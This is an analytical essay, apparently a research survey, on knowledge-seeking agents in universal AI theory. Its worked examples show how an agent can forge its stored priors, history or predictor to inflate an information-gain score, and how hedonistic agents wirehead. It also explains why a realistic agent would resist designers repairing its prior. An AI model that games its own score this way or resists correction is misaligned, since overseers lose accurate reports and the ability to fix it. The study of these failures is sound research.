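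Ring and Orseau claimed in their Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeker cannot be reduced to a survival agent in this way. They argued for this using a simpler, related agent that seeks surprise and gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. This agent would be equivalent to a survival agent if it were surprised exactly when its code was intact. Ring and Orseau assumed that an altered agent only ever receives the predictable observation 0, so an agent needs its original code to be surprised. But an intelligent agent with its original code may still predict everything correctly in a dull environment, and so never be surprised. (The arrows in the printed argument point the other way, but the reasons fit only this reading.) So the surprise-seeker has to keep its code and also look for things it can't predict.

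This argument is a good reason to think that a knowledge-seeker's goal differs from mere survival. But it concerns a substitute agent and relies heavily on an assumption about altered agents. The Simpleton Gambit breaks that assumption, because a simpleton there receives highly complex observations. The argument also assumes that surprise is measured against the original predictor. A damaged predictor that always predicted a picture of a tree would be wrong every time the agent looked at the lamp, and the agent would need no intelligence to keep it wrong.

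### What the model leaves untested

We can try out belief tampering in equation (4). After the agent presses left and sees the light, ρ(h) is 3/8 and only q2 and q4 remain. The agent could then switch to a copy of its code that treats the prior of q4 as zero.

1. If it keeps its code and presses the right lever, ρ(h) will be 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/8 with probability 1/3. The expected utility is about −0.21.
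2. If it switches, the copy is certain that q2 is true and expects to learn nothing from either lever. It may press left forever, in which case ρ(h) stays at 3/8 and the utility is −0.375.
3. The copy would calculate ρ(h) as 1/4, since q2 is the only program left on its list. By its own count it would be better off immediately, without having pressed anything.

The agent doesn't switch, because equation (4) doesn't use the copy's count of 1/4. In the calculation, the copy only chooses actions, and the planning code then scores them with its own ρ.

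The same holds for any replacement code. The planning code could always choose an action that is at least as good, by its own formula, as the one the replacement would choose. So a corrupted predictor can't raise the agent's score, though it can lower it by making the agent act badly. The only exception is when the environment responds to the code itself, as in the gambit, and then the gain comes from new observations.

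Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeker "behaves in accordance with its design". Their model supports this for an agent whose learning is always measured with an undamaged ρ. Under that assumption, the agent gains nothing by tampering with its beliefs, so the model can't show that the agent would resist tampering.

The model also rules out other failures that an embedded agent could face. The code receives the true history at every step, so the agent's memory can't fail, and the executor runs outside the world, where nothing can slow or damage it.

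In the online discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one participant argued that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, might notice that the contents of its RAM match its calculations but would not believe that changing the RAM could change those calculations. It "wouldn't pay a penny" to protect the RAM's contents from a cosmic ray. Another participant replied that such an agent could still learn a very accurate model of a machine like itself. If the first participant is right, a fully dualist knowledge-seeker would have no reason to edit or protect its stored prior.

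### An agent computed by its world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the external executor. They did it in two stages. In the first, which they called space embedding, the environment can read and write everything the agent has, including its memory, but an outside machine still runs the code. In the second, space-time embedding, the environment does the computing too. The agent is then just a block of memory somewhere in the world, and the world's own laws determine what happens to it. Its value is

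V(π₍<t₎) = the sum over all π₍t₎ of ρ(π₍t₎ | π₍<t₎) × [γ₍t₎ × u(π₍1:t₎) + V(π₍1:t₎)].

Here π₍t₎ is the content of the block at step t, π₍<t₎ is everything the block contained before then, and π₍1:t₎ also includes step t. ρ is a model of the universe that predicts how the block will change, u is the utility and γ₍t₎ is the weight given to step t. The formula no longer includes actions and observations, because they are now just changes to bits. The best agent is the initial block with the highest value among all blocks up to a fixed length in bits. Orseau and Ring described this limit as the most that programmers are prepared to write.

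Orseau and Ring illustrated the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. If moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one that avoids them longest, and with enough cells the square might have to be intelligent to do so. The agent may drift away from its original square or merge with its surroundings. They pointed out that the utility function helps define the best agent, but that the agent need not contain a representation of it.

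This also puts the score out of the agent's reach. The designers do the scoring, instead of the planning code as in equation (4), by deciding which initial block to build, and the block can't change what they meant by u. A designer who wanted a knowledge-seeker would still have to choose u, and both obvious choices go wrong.

One choice is u = −ρ(π₍1:t₎), which gives a high score to a block whose contents are improbable under the designer's model. A block that fills itself with Geiger counter readings would score very well, for the same reason that the 2011 agent prefers random pictures.

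The other is to read the agent's beliefs out of the block. Suppose u calculates −ρ(h) from the four stored priors and the stored record of the lever box. A program that leaves the priors alone and presses both levers has an expected utility of −0.34, while one that overwrites each prior with 1/1000 gets −0.004 without touching a lever. The definition selects the highest-scoring initial block, so it selects the program that forges its priors. Without the assumption that protected ρ in equation (4), belief tampering becomes the best strategy for any agent whose score is calculated from whatever is stored in it.

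Some people thought the framework too general because it counts any block of bits as an agent. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it does cover stones, but that the real world includes stones too, and that if the result is hard to work with, "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a similar model more structure by having the agent approve a change to itself only if it finds a proof. They warned that an agent with too much power to reason about its successors can become inconsistent and make obviously bad changes, while one with too little can't make obviously good ones.

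### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, thought that space-time embedding probably captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubted that it was a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. They made a smaller change to AIXI. Its usual predictor takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the observations, while their version, joint AIXI, predicts both together, as if the same laws produced them. This is the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world. According to Wyeth and Hutter, people usually assumed that it would fail but didn't prove it.

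Because none of AIXI's hypotheses can describe its own behaviour exactly, Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They showed that joint AIXI's predictor can then fail to learn an extremely simple world, in which each observation copies the action before it. Program q2, where the lamp lights for the left lever and stays dark for the right one, is such a world. For some infinite sequence of presses, the probability that the predictor gives to the lamp's correct behaviour falls towards zero.

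That would badly mislead a knowledge-seeker scored by −ρ(h). With the joint predictor, the true program's prior (1/4 for q2) no longer sets a lower bound on ρ(h), so the agent could appear to learn more and more forever from a lamp that only copies its lever. No one has altered its beliefs in this case, and the predictor is working as designed.

Wyeth and Hutter pointed out that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions, so they didn't know whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments. A knowledge-seeker is more worrying than a reward-seeker because it picks its actions to make ρ(h) small, but no one has shown that it would find one of these sequences, none of which is computable. The failure can also be partly repaired. The joint predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because it allows for the sequence ending. Wyeth and Hutter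 showed that if these probabilities are divided by their total, so that they add up to 1, the predictor learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They thought it unlikely that this would extend to environments that involve chance, but left the question open.

Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence, and the repair doesn't change that. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted what the agent has just done, even before any observation arrives. Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about itself, that it presses left nine times out of ten or that it presses right nine times out of ten, and both make the same predictions about the lamp. If it presses right, its beliefs shift to 9 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, an information gain of 0.53 bits. If it then presses left, they shift back to even, a further gain of 0.74 bits. An agent that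 added up these gains would total 1.27 bits, even though its beliefs would be the same as at the start.

Orseau's argument that an agent already knows what it will plant in the world works only if the agent learns nothing from its own choices. An agent that has to predict its own actions lacks this protection, and could raise a score based on changes in its beliefs just by doing something it didn't expect to do.

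Wyeth and Hutter aimed to describe how this approach fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats joint AIXI as an illustration of the problem, not a proposed solution. It adds that the combined history of agent and environment may fall outside the class that joint AIXI considers, even when the environment belongs to that class.

Wyeth and Hutter preferred an alternative, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can consult an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself, and it no longer has to treat its own actions as if an adversary chose them. However, it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter said it isn't clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

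## Can an agent gain information by rewriting its own beliefs?

An agent whose score depends only on its own stored numbers does best by forging them, as the four forged priors under space-time embedding showed. A score that also depends on the facts should be harder to cheat. A two-hypothesis example is enough to compare the two kinds of score.

The agent wants to know whether the battery that powers the lever box is charged or flat. Its prior is 0.9 for charged and 0.1 for flat. A meter on the side of the box gives the right reading 80% of the time in either case. After reading the meter, the agent writes its new beliefs to a file, and it can write beliefs other than those Bayes' rule gives.

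### Two ways to score a change of belief

Here θ is a hypothesis, p(θ) is its prior probability, x is the meter's reading, and s(θ | x) is the probability of θ in the file after that reading. If the agent learns honestly, s(θ | x) equals the posterior p(θ | x).

The belief-change score is KL(s ‖ p), the divergence of the file from the prior. It is the information gain of the 2013 agent, KL-KSA, except that the new beliefs come from the file instead of the Bayesian posterior that Orseau and colleagues used. The formula does not include the actual state of the battery.

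The truth-anchored score depends on that state. If θ* is the true hypothesis, the score is

log₂ [s(θ* | x) / p(θ*)],

so doubling the probability of the truth earns one bit and halving it costs one bit. An honest agent can expect these results:

| Meter reads | Chance | Stored beliefs, charged / flat | Belief-change score | Truth-anchored score if charged | Truth-anchored score if flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
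| "charged" | 0.74 | 0.973 / 0.027 | 0.06 | +0.11 | −1.89 |
| "flat" | 0.26 | 0.692 / 0.308 | 0.24 | −0.38 | +1.62 |

When the meter is wrong, an honest agent moves away from the truth, so its truth-anchored score is negative, but its belief-change score is still positive. Before looking, the agent knows neither the battery's state nor what the meter will read, so it can only plan with averages. When it weights the cases by its own prior, both scores average about 0.10 bits.

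### The proof

The two averages agree for every prior and every sensor, as long as the agent updates honestly. Let T be the expected truth-anchored score:

T = the sum over all x and θ of p(x) × p(θ | x) × log₂ [s(θ | x) / p(θ)].

1. Suppose that s is the posterior. For each reading x, the sum over θ is then the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is also the belief-change score for that reading. Averaged over the readings, both scores equal the mutual information between the battery and the meter, written I. This is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.
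2. Now let s be anything else. The fraction s(θ | x) / p(θ) is the product of p(θ | x) / p(θ) and s(θ | x) / p(θ | x), and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The first factor contributes I, as before. The second contributes minus the divergence of the file from the posterior, so

   T = I − the sum over all x of p(x) × KL(p(· | x) ‖ s(· | x)).

3. The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1. Putting t = s(θ | x) / p(θ | x) and averaging with the posterior shows that the average of ln t is at most the total of the file's probabilities minus 1, which is zero. The two sides are equal only if the file matches the posterior exactly.

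An agent that uses its present beliefs to predict its truth-anchored score always expects a lower score if it stores anything other than the posterior. The expected loss equals the expected divergence of the stored beliefs from the posterior. An agent that ignores the meter and keeps its prior loses exactly I, the information it failed to use.

The third step requires the numbers in the file to add up to no more than 1. If the agent wrote 1 next to both "charged" and "flat", it would get the highest possible truth-anchored score whatever the state of the battery, so whoever computes the score has to check the total.

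Suppose instead that the agent ignores the meter and writes 0.01 for charged and 0.99 for flat. Its belief-change score is

0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.9) + 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.1) = 3.21 bits,

about thirty times what honest updating earns on average. The expected truth-anchored score is

0.9 × log₂(0.01/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.99/0.1) = −5.51 bits.

Tampering leaves the agent about 5.6 bits worse off on average, including the 0.10 bits it could have gained from the meter. The proof covers only this average. If the battery is flat, the forged file gets 3.31 bits even on the truth-anchored score, but the agent gives a flat battery only a one-in-ten chance.

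The belief-change score is highest when an agent becomes certain of whatever it thought least likely. With this prior, becoming certain that the battery is flat would score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. With a prior like AIXI's, the score has no upper limit. A program 1,000 bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), so an agent could pick such a program at random, rewrite its beliefs to be certain of it, and score 1,000 bits.

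### A belief swapped back and forth

An agent can also earn the same bits over and over. Suppose that it swaps its two numbers, turning 0.9/0.1 into 0.1/0.9. The belief-change score is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) = 2.54 bits.

Swapping them back gains another 2.54 bits, because the sum has the same terms. Each cycle therefore yields about 5.07 bits and leaves the file as it was. More extreme beliefs yield more, and swapping 0.999 with 0.001 and back gains nearly 20 bits.

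An honest agent could not expect to earn this much about the battery. However many readings it takes, its expected total is at most the entropy of its prior, which is 0.47 bits. A single run can exceed this limit by luck. If the meter reads "charged" and then "flat", the agent's beliefs return to 0.9/0.1, yet the belief-change scores for the two steps add up to 0.15 bits. But the agent can't choose what the meter will read, and the sum stays under the limit when averaged over all the readings it might get. An agent that swaps numbers in a file can exceed the limit without luck.

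The truth-anchored score of a cycle is zero. If the battery is charged, the first swap costs log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the second one returns them. If it is flat, the agent gains 3.17 bits and then loses them. Longer loops give the same result, because the logarithms cancel at every intermediate step and only the starting and final probabilities of the truth remain:

log₂ [s₁/p] + log₂ [s₂/s₁] + log₂ [s₃/s₂] = log₂ [s₃/p].

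If an agent adds up truth-anchored scores, its total therefore depends only on its starting and final beliefs, so it has no reason to prefer a roundabout route between them.

### Forging the prior, the record or the predictor

The 2011 agent's utility, −ρ(h), does not compare the agent's old and new beliefs, and the agent could increase this utility by changing the stored priors, the record or the predictor. Suppose q2 is true, only the left lever lights the lamp, and the agent has pressed left and seen the light.

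| What happens next | Recomputed ρ(h) | Utility | Probability the agent now gives to q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | −0.375 | 2/3 |
| It presses right and sees no light | 1/4 | −0.25 | 1 |
| It rewrites the record as "left, dark; right, light" | 1/8 | −0.125 | 0 |
| It rewrites the priors as 99/100 for q1, 2/300 for q2, 0 for q3 and 1/300 for q4 | 1/100 | −0.01 | 2/3 |
| It adds "left, dark" to the record beside "left, light" | 0 | 0 | None: no program is left |
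| It changes the predictor to reject every program | 0 | 0 | None: no program is left |

Pressing the right lever is the best thing that an honest agent can do, and it leaves the agent certain of the truth. Every forgery in the table scores better. The two that score highest leave the agent with no beliefs, because −ρ(h) counts every program that fails as progress, including the true one. The utility cannot go above zero, and the agent reaches zero by recording a contradiction. (Erasing entries has the opposite effect on this particular score, because programs return to the list and ρ(h) rises.)

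The forged priors also show a weakness in the truth-anchored score. They keep q2 twice as likely as q4, so the agent's beliefs about the lamp and its predictions don't change. But if whoever computes the score takes the prior from the edited file, the probability of q2 seems to have risen from 2/300 to 2/3, a gain of 6.64 bits. The agent's real gain from seeing the light was 1.42 bits. The proof assumes that p stays fixed while s varies, but an agent that can lower its own prior can appear to have learned a great deal without changing any of its present beliefs.

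### Information as a kind of utility

Both scores come from older work in statistics, where nobody needed to distinguish them. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) considered experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" rather than to reach a decision. He measured the information in an experiment by the quantity I.

Others thought that a scientist should design experiments to maximise expected utility, like any other decision-maker. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that Lindley's approach is a special case of theirs. The scientist chooses which probability distribution to report, and the utility of the report depends on how much probability it gives to the truth. *Changes in Utility as Information* describes the central step as well known: if the utility is the logarithm of that probability,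 scientists expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The third step of the proof uses the same inequality. The truth-anchored score is Bernardo's kind of utility, with the prior as the starting point.

These statisticians assumed that the scientist had already updated honestly and was only choosing what to report. A scientist who reported 0.01/0.99 would therefore be lying about a belief that remained intact. An embedded agent has no separate belief behind the report, because it will use whatever it writes to the file from then on.

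*Changes in Utility as Information* also considers a cruder utility, which is 1 for naming the true hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Under this utility, a single reading of the battery meter has no value. The agent would answer "charged" before looking and also after a reading of "flat", since charged would still have a probability of 0.69, so it expects to be right 90% of the time either way. Taking two readings raises its chance of being right to 92.8%, because it will change its answer if both are "flat". The logarithmic score assigns value to the first reading too, although that reading alone could not change the agent's answer.

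### Why an agent should want to look

In this example, more readings never made the agent expect to do worse. Under certain conditions, the same is true for all decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility always prefers to collect free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

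Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that can choose a different tax system for each state will do at least as well as one that must choose a single system for the whole country, because it could always pick the same one everywhere. Each possible observation is like a state, so an agent that looks first can choose the best action for each observation, while an agent that doesn't look must choose one action for all of them.

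They point out that the proof assumes that the observation doesn't affect anything the success of the agent's actions depends on, and that the agent knows in advance it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An embedded agent can't always count on either. If reading the meter triggered a circuit that wrote 0.01/0.99 into the agent's file, the agent would then say "flat", and by its present beliefs it would be right only 10% of the time. It should therefore not read the meter, even though reading it is free.

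Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which an agent updates correctly but would still do better not to look. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If they think these three equally likely, they will give a probability of 2/3 to even, although 53 is odd. The same error occurs wherever the hand is. Ahmed and Salow offer bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. Anyone who looks first will buy the losing bet, and can know this beforehand.

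The glance gives this person 4.32 truth-anchored bits about the position of the hand, because the probability of the true position rises from 1/60 to 1/3. They are certain to lose 0.58 truth-anchored bits about whether the position is odd or even, although their belief-change score for that question is positive, at 0.08 bits. This doesn't break the inequality, because the proof assumes that an agent conditions on everything it has received. Someone who knew that their evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand was at 53, since no other position produces that evidence. Ahmed and Salow argue that people may not know exactly what their evidence is. They admit that many will find this hard to believe, and reply only that the opposite is not obvious either. The problem seems less serious for a program that can read back the exact bits from its sensor, but it would matter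 for an agent that could inspect its own files only imperfectly.

### Conditionalizing and accuracy

Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives two reasons to update by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditionalizing. The pragmatic reason, due to Peter M. Brown in 1976, is that an agent expects to make the best decisions later if its later beliefs are the posterior. For example, if the agent has to name the battery's state, forging beliefs of 0.01/0.99 cuts its chance of being right from 90% to 10%.

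The other answer is about accuracy alone. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, give each agent an epistemic utility, which depends on what the agent believes and how the world is, but not on what it does with its beliefs. They prove that conditionalising is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. Their proof covers many measures of accuracy, including the logarithmic score.

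The measure has to be proper, which means that an agent with any given beliefs expects those beliefs to score better than any others would. Scoring the agent by the probability it gives to the truth, without the logarithm, isn't proper. With beliefs of 0.9/0.1, the agent expects a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If it rewrote its beliefs to be certain that the battery is charged, it would expect 0.9. So it would tamper, and every honest posterior would be open to the same exaggeration. The belief-change score isn't proper either. It doesn't depend on the truth, so whatever the agent believes, some other set of beliefs will usually score higher.

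Greaves and Wallace's result relies on expectations calculated from the agent's own prior, which might be badly wrong. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) avoids this reliance. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) summarises this type of argument as showing that, for anyone who doesn't conditionalize, another pair of prior and posterior beliefs is guaranteed to be more accurate.

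In the battery example, an agent that starts with 0.9/0.1 and swaps to 0.1/0.9 without any evidence gives the truth a probability of 0.9 at one time and 0.1 at the other, whether the battery is charged or flat. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.47 bits, while an agent that believed 0.5/0.5 both times would score −2 bits. The swapping agent therefore scores 1.47 bits lower in either case, so the comparison doesn't depend on a prior.

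### Nobody has the truth to check against

Calculating the truth-anchored score requires knowing θ*, the true hypothesis, which is what the agent is meant to find out. In a laboratory test, someone could open the box and measure the battery. In use, the designer has to estimate the score, and the estimate depends on whose probabilities are used in place of the truth.

Suppose that the agent writes its forged 0.01/0.99 and then estimates its truth-anchored score with the beliefs it now has. It will weight each possible truth by s instead of p and calculate

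the sum over all θ of s(θ | x) × log₂ [s(θ | x) / p(θ)],

which is the belief-change score. So the 3.21 bits are not just an accounting error. They are what the tampered agent would sincerely estimate that it had learned about the battery. Before the change, the same formula with the prior's weights gave −5.51. Whether the agent tampers depends on which of these two estimates it uses when it plans.

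The inequality also gives the agent a reason to keep false beliefs once it has them. If someone offers to restore the old file, the tampered agent will judge the offer by its current beliefs and expect to lose 3.21 bits by accepting. Only evidence can change its mind. Each "charged" reading multiplies the odds in favour of charged by four, so once the agent has seen four more "charged" readings than "flat" ones, it will again think that the battery is probably charged. If the agent wrote 0 instead of 0.01, it can never recover in this way, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

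A designer could also check the agent's beliefs against later observations, even without knowing the truth. This works only if the agent cannot manipulate the observations or the record of them.

### Trading one false belief for other knowledge

An agent that plans with its unaltered beliefs and knows exactly what it would lose by tampering may still choose to tamper. The proof compares different files for the same observations, so it doesn't directly apply when the file's contents affect what the agent observes.

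Imagine a locked room next to the lever box. A circuit reads the agent's file and unlocks the door only if the file gives a flat battery a probability of at least 0.99. The room contains ten more levers, each equally likely to work or not, and pressing a lever shows whether it works. An honest agent reads the meter, expects to gain 0.10 bits and stays outside. An agent that forges its file expects to lose 5.51 bits about the battery and gain 10 about the levers, for a total of 4.49, so forging is the better plan by the truth-anchored score. In general, forging is better whenever the extra information exceeds the expected divergence of the forged file from the posterior. If the room contained only five levers, the agent would not forge its file, because it would expect to lose more bits about the battery than it gained about the levers.

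This agent hasn't faked its learning, because it does learn about ten levers. But it has deliberately made itself wrong about the battery, and a score that adds up bits is the same whether the designer cares about the battery or the levers.

Philosophers have discussed a similar case since 2013. Emily is walking in a garden where a child is playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she assigns probability x to there being a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − x/2, which is 1/2 if she is certain. So the less confident she is that the child she can plainly see is there, the easier it is to predict what the other ten will do.

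Her inaccuracy is the sum of −log₂ of the probability she gives to each thing that actually happens. If she is certain of the child she sees, she loses nothing on that child and one bit on each of the other ten, for a total of 10 bits. If she lowers her belief in the first child to 0.06, she loses 4.1 bits there and expects to lose only 0.19 on each of the others, for a total of about 6. The logarithmic score keeps her from lowering that belief to zero, where the loss would be infinite, but it still allows her to gain by believing something absurd. With four children or fewer in the summerhouse, she would do better to believe what she sees.

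Most people would say that Emily is being irrational, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* lists trade-offs among the objections to judging beliefs by their results. One response is that each belief should depend only on the evidence that bears on it, whatever other effects it might have. Some philosophers think there is no good independent argument for banning trade-offs in this way. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, think writers in this field have conflated two projects. They argue that propriety cannot be true if epistemic decision theory is understood as they think it should be. That would remove the assumption that both Greaves and Wallace's proof and the truth-anchored score rely on.

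The locked room requires only a circuit that can read a file, however strange Emily's story may sound. If an agent is outside its world, its beliefs can affect events only through its actions, but a program, a person or another agent could read an embedded agent's file and respond. Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit was an earlier trade of this kind, in which the agent gave up its whole mind to see a screen.

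A designer could rule out such trades with an honesty constraint that lets the agent store only the posterior, no matter what it would gain by storing something else. The agent would then never enter the locked room. But if it discovered a bug in its predictor, the same constraint would stop it from fixing the bug, because the repaired beliefs would differ from the posterior that the faulty predictor computes.

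## Whose beliefs score a change the agent makes to itself?

An agent that forges its beliefs about the battery loses 5.51 bits if the change is scored with its old beliefs, and gains 3.21 bits if it is scored with its new ones. So its designer has to decide in advance which beliefs the agent will use to judge a change to itself. The same problem arises for any agent that can alter its own goals, and Everitt and colleagues analyzed it in general terms in 2016.

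They started from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an intelligent system will protect its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. They wanted to know when this is true.

### Three ways to value a change

In their model, every action has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move. The other chooses either the agent's next policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) or its next utility function. The agent can make any change at any time. No real program has that much freedom, but a proof that such an agent won't harm itself also covers agents with less power. Learning does not count as a change, because an agent that updates its estimates from observations is still following a single policy, which maps each possible history to an action.

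Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it send a command setting its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Once it has sent this command, the agent has a perfect score and no reason to play well. It only has to make sure nobody changes the function back.

Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action. Let u and π be its present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it will have after action a. The new history is h′, and E is the average over the observations the agent expects. V^π(h′) is the value of everything after h′ if policy π picks the actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. Everitt and colleagues compared three agents:

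- The hedonistic agent uses Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]. It scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- The ignorant agent uses Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V^π(h′)]. It scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will go on picking the actions whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent uses Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V^π′(h′)]. It also scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts what the changed agent will actually do. The planning code in equation (4) works this way.

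They proved a theorem about each. For a hedonistic agent, installing the constant utility function u′ = 1 is always optimal. This yields 1 at every step, totalling 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can do better. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts its changed behaviour, so foresight alone doesn't solve the problem.

An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident.

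A realistic agent may change its policy, but each policy it adopts will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. If a successor would act worse after some observation that might really occur, the agent can foresee this and includes that case in its average. It therefore values the successor less than its present policy and keeps the present one.

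Everitt and colleagues concluded that self-modification is harmless only for the realistic agent. This follows partly from their definitions, because they measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which a realistic agent also maximises. They call its good performance "nearly tautological". Their theorem's main contribution is to extend Hibbard's result, that at least one optimal agent leaves itself alone, to every optimal agent, however it chooses between equally good actions. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its observations, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it.

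### When the goal contains the prior

Changing a reward-seeker's prior changes what the agent expects but not what it wants, because its utility is just the reward in its latest observation. A knowledge-seeker's utility function, however, contains the prior, ρ. Everitt and colleagues write it as u(h) = 1 − ρ(h), which ranks histories in the same order as −ρ(h) but stays between 0 and 1. Replacing ρ in this formula gives the agent a new goal.

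They mention the knowledge-seeker only as an example of a utility function, and they assume that an agent's beliefs don't depend on the changes it has made to itself. What each of their agents would do with a new prior is therefore inferred from their definitions.

Suppose someone offers the agent a prior that makes everything surprising by giving all its weight to a fifth program, q5, in which the lamp turns purple at every press. The weights still add up to 1, so checking the total would reveal nothing wrong. But the real lamp can only light or stay dark, so after any press the new ρ(h) is 0 and the new utility is 1. This prior has the same effect as the chess agent's command.

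The agent has two presses left, adds up its utility after each one without discounting, and uses its original prior to predict the lamp. If it refuses the offer, it presses left and then right, and expects a utility of 0.47 after the first press and 0.66 after the second. If it accepts, it will no longer care which lever it presses, and we assume it would then press left twice.

| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Response |
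|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.13 | 2 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | 1.13 | 1.13 | Doesn't mind, so it may accept |
| Realistic | 1.13 | 0.94 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues require beliefs to leave every possible observation some probability, so q5 could have nearly all the weight but not all of it. Suppose it has 99.9%, and the other four programs share the remaining 0.1% in their original proportions. Then, for every real history, ρ(h) is a thousandth of what it was, and the agent ranks its options as before. The realistic agent would have no reason to reject this change, because its successor would still press both levers. The hedonistic agent would choose it, since its utility would be above 0.999 after a single press. It would go on exploring, but its score would no longer measure how much it had learned.

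Everitt and colleagues list three problems with realistic agents, and not all of them apply to a knowledge-seeker.

- Designers often make agents explore by having them act at random now and then. This usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove it. A knowledge-seeker explores because that is its goal, so it has no such reason to stop.
- If an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to become one that doesn't learn. A knowledge-seeker might seem to have this problem if it counts each gain from its latest beliefs, because its starting point keeps moving. But expected gains in bits add up. Pressing left is worth 0.95 bits and pressing right afterwards is worth 0.80 on average, which together make the 1.75 bits that the agent expects to gain from both when it counts from its original prior.
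- A realistic agent resists designers who want to correct its goal. This problem does apply. If the designers discover that the prior left out an important hypothesis, the agent will judge the repaired version by the faulty prior, and will resist the repair if the repaired agent would do worse by that measure.

### The two jobs of ρ

The last problem arises because equation (4) uses ρ both to predict the next observation and to score the result, though prediction and scoring don't have to use the same probabilities.

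In 2011, Ring and Orseau put the true environment μ into only one of the optimal agent's three equations and kept ρ as its scoring prior. If they had replaced ρ there too, the knowledge-seeking agent would have had no reason to prefer one action over another in a deterministic environment, because μ gives probability 1 to whatever actually happens and the agent's utility would always have been −1.

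*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the companion to the 2016 paper on self-modification, divides an agent's beliefs in a similar way. One distribution, B, covers what the agent's actions will lead to and what rewards it will observe, and another, C, covers which utility function is the right one. For a chess agent, B predicts the position after a move and C is about how good that position is.

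A knowledge-seeker with two copies of ρ could improve the copy it predicts with and leave its scoring prior unchanged. Lowering q2's stored prior to gain 6.64 bits would then fail, because the agent would still score its gain from the original prior. A realistic agent would also not object to a predictor that does the same calculations faster. Everitt and colleagues cite this kind of improvement as a reason not to punish all self-modification.

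But the two copies can come to differ, and the agent may then seek out things it already knows. Suppose an engineer opens the box, sees that the right lever works, and installs a predictor that is certain of this, while the scoring prior still gives it a probability of 1/4. A new lever rings either a high or a low bell, and both copies assign each a probability of 1/2. The agent has one press left. If it presses the right lever, the lamp will light, as it already knows, and its utility will be −1/4. If it presses the new lever, it will learn which bell rings, but its utility will be −1/2. It therefore presses the right lever and learns nothing.

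This wouldn't happen if the agent had read about the right lever in a manual. The manual's text would be an observation in the history, which both copies take into account. The copies disagree only about things that reached the predictor through belief tampering, which includes honest repairs. The engineer could prevent the wasted press by also updating the scoring prior, but if an engineer can edit that prior, the agent may be able to edit it too.

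### Which paths lead to the score

Most research on tampering is about agents that seek reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, placed such an agent inside its environment by adding a corruption function. At each step, this function takes the agent's policy, its action and the state of the world, and returns the policy for the next step. A "self-corruption aware" agent, like the realistic agent, predicts what will happen if it adopts a policy, given that the world may later change that policy. An unaware agent, like the ignorant agent, predicts what would happen if the policy stayed in force forever.

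A corrupted prior would count as a corrupted policy in this model, because the agent's beliefs help determine its actions, but Everitt and Hutter don't single it out. Their report's table of contents lists a section on data corruption but none on belief corruption, and when they suggest tracking the agent's components separately, their examples are its utility and value functions.

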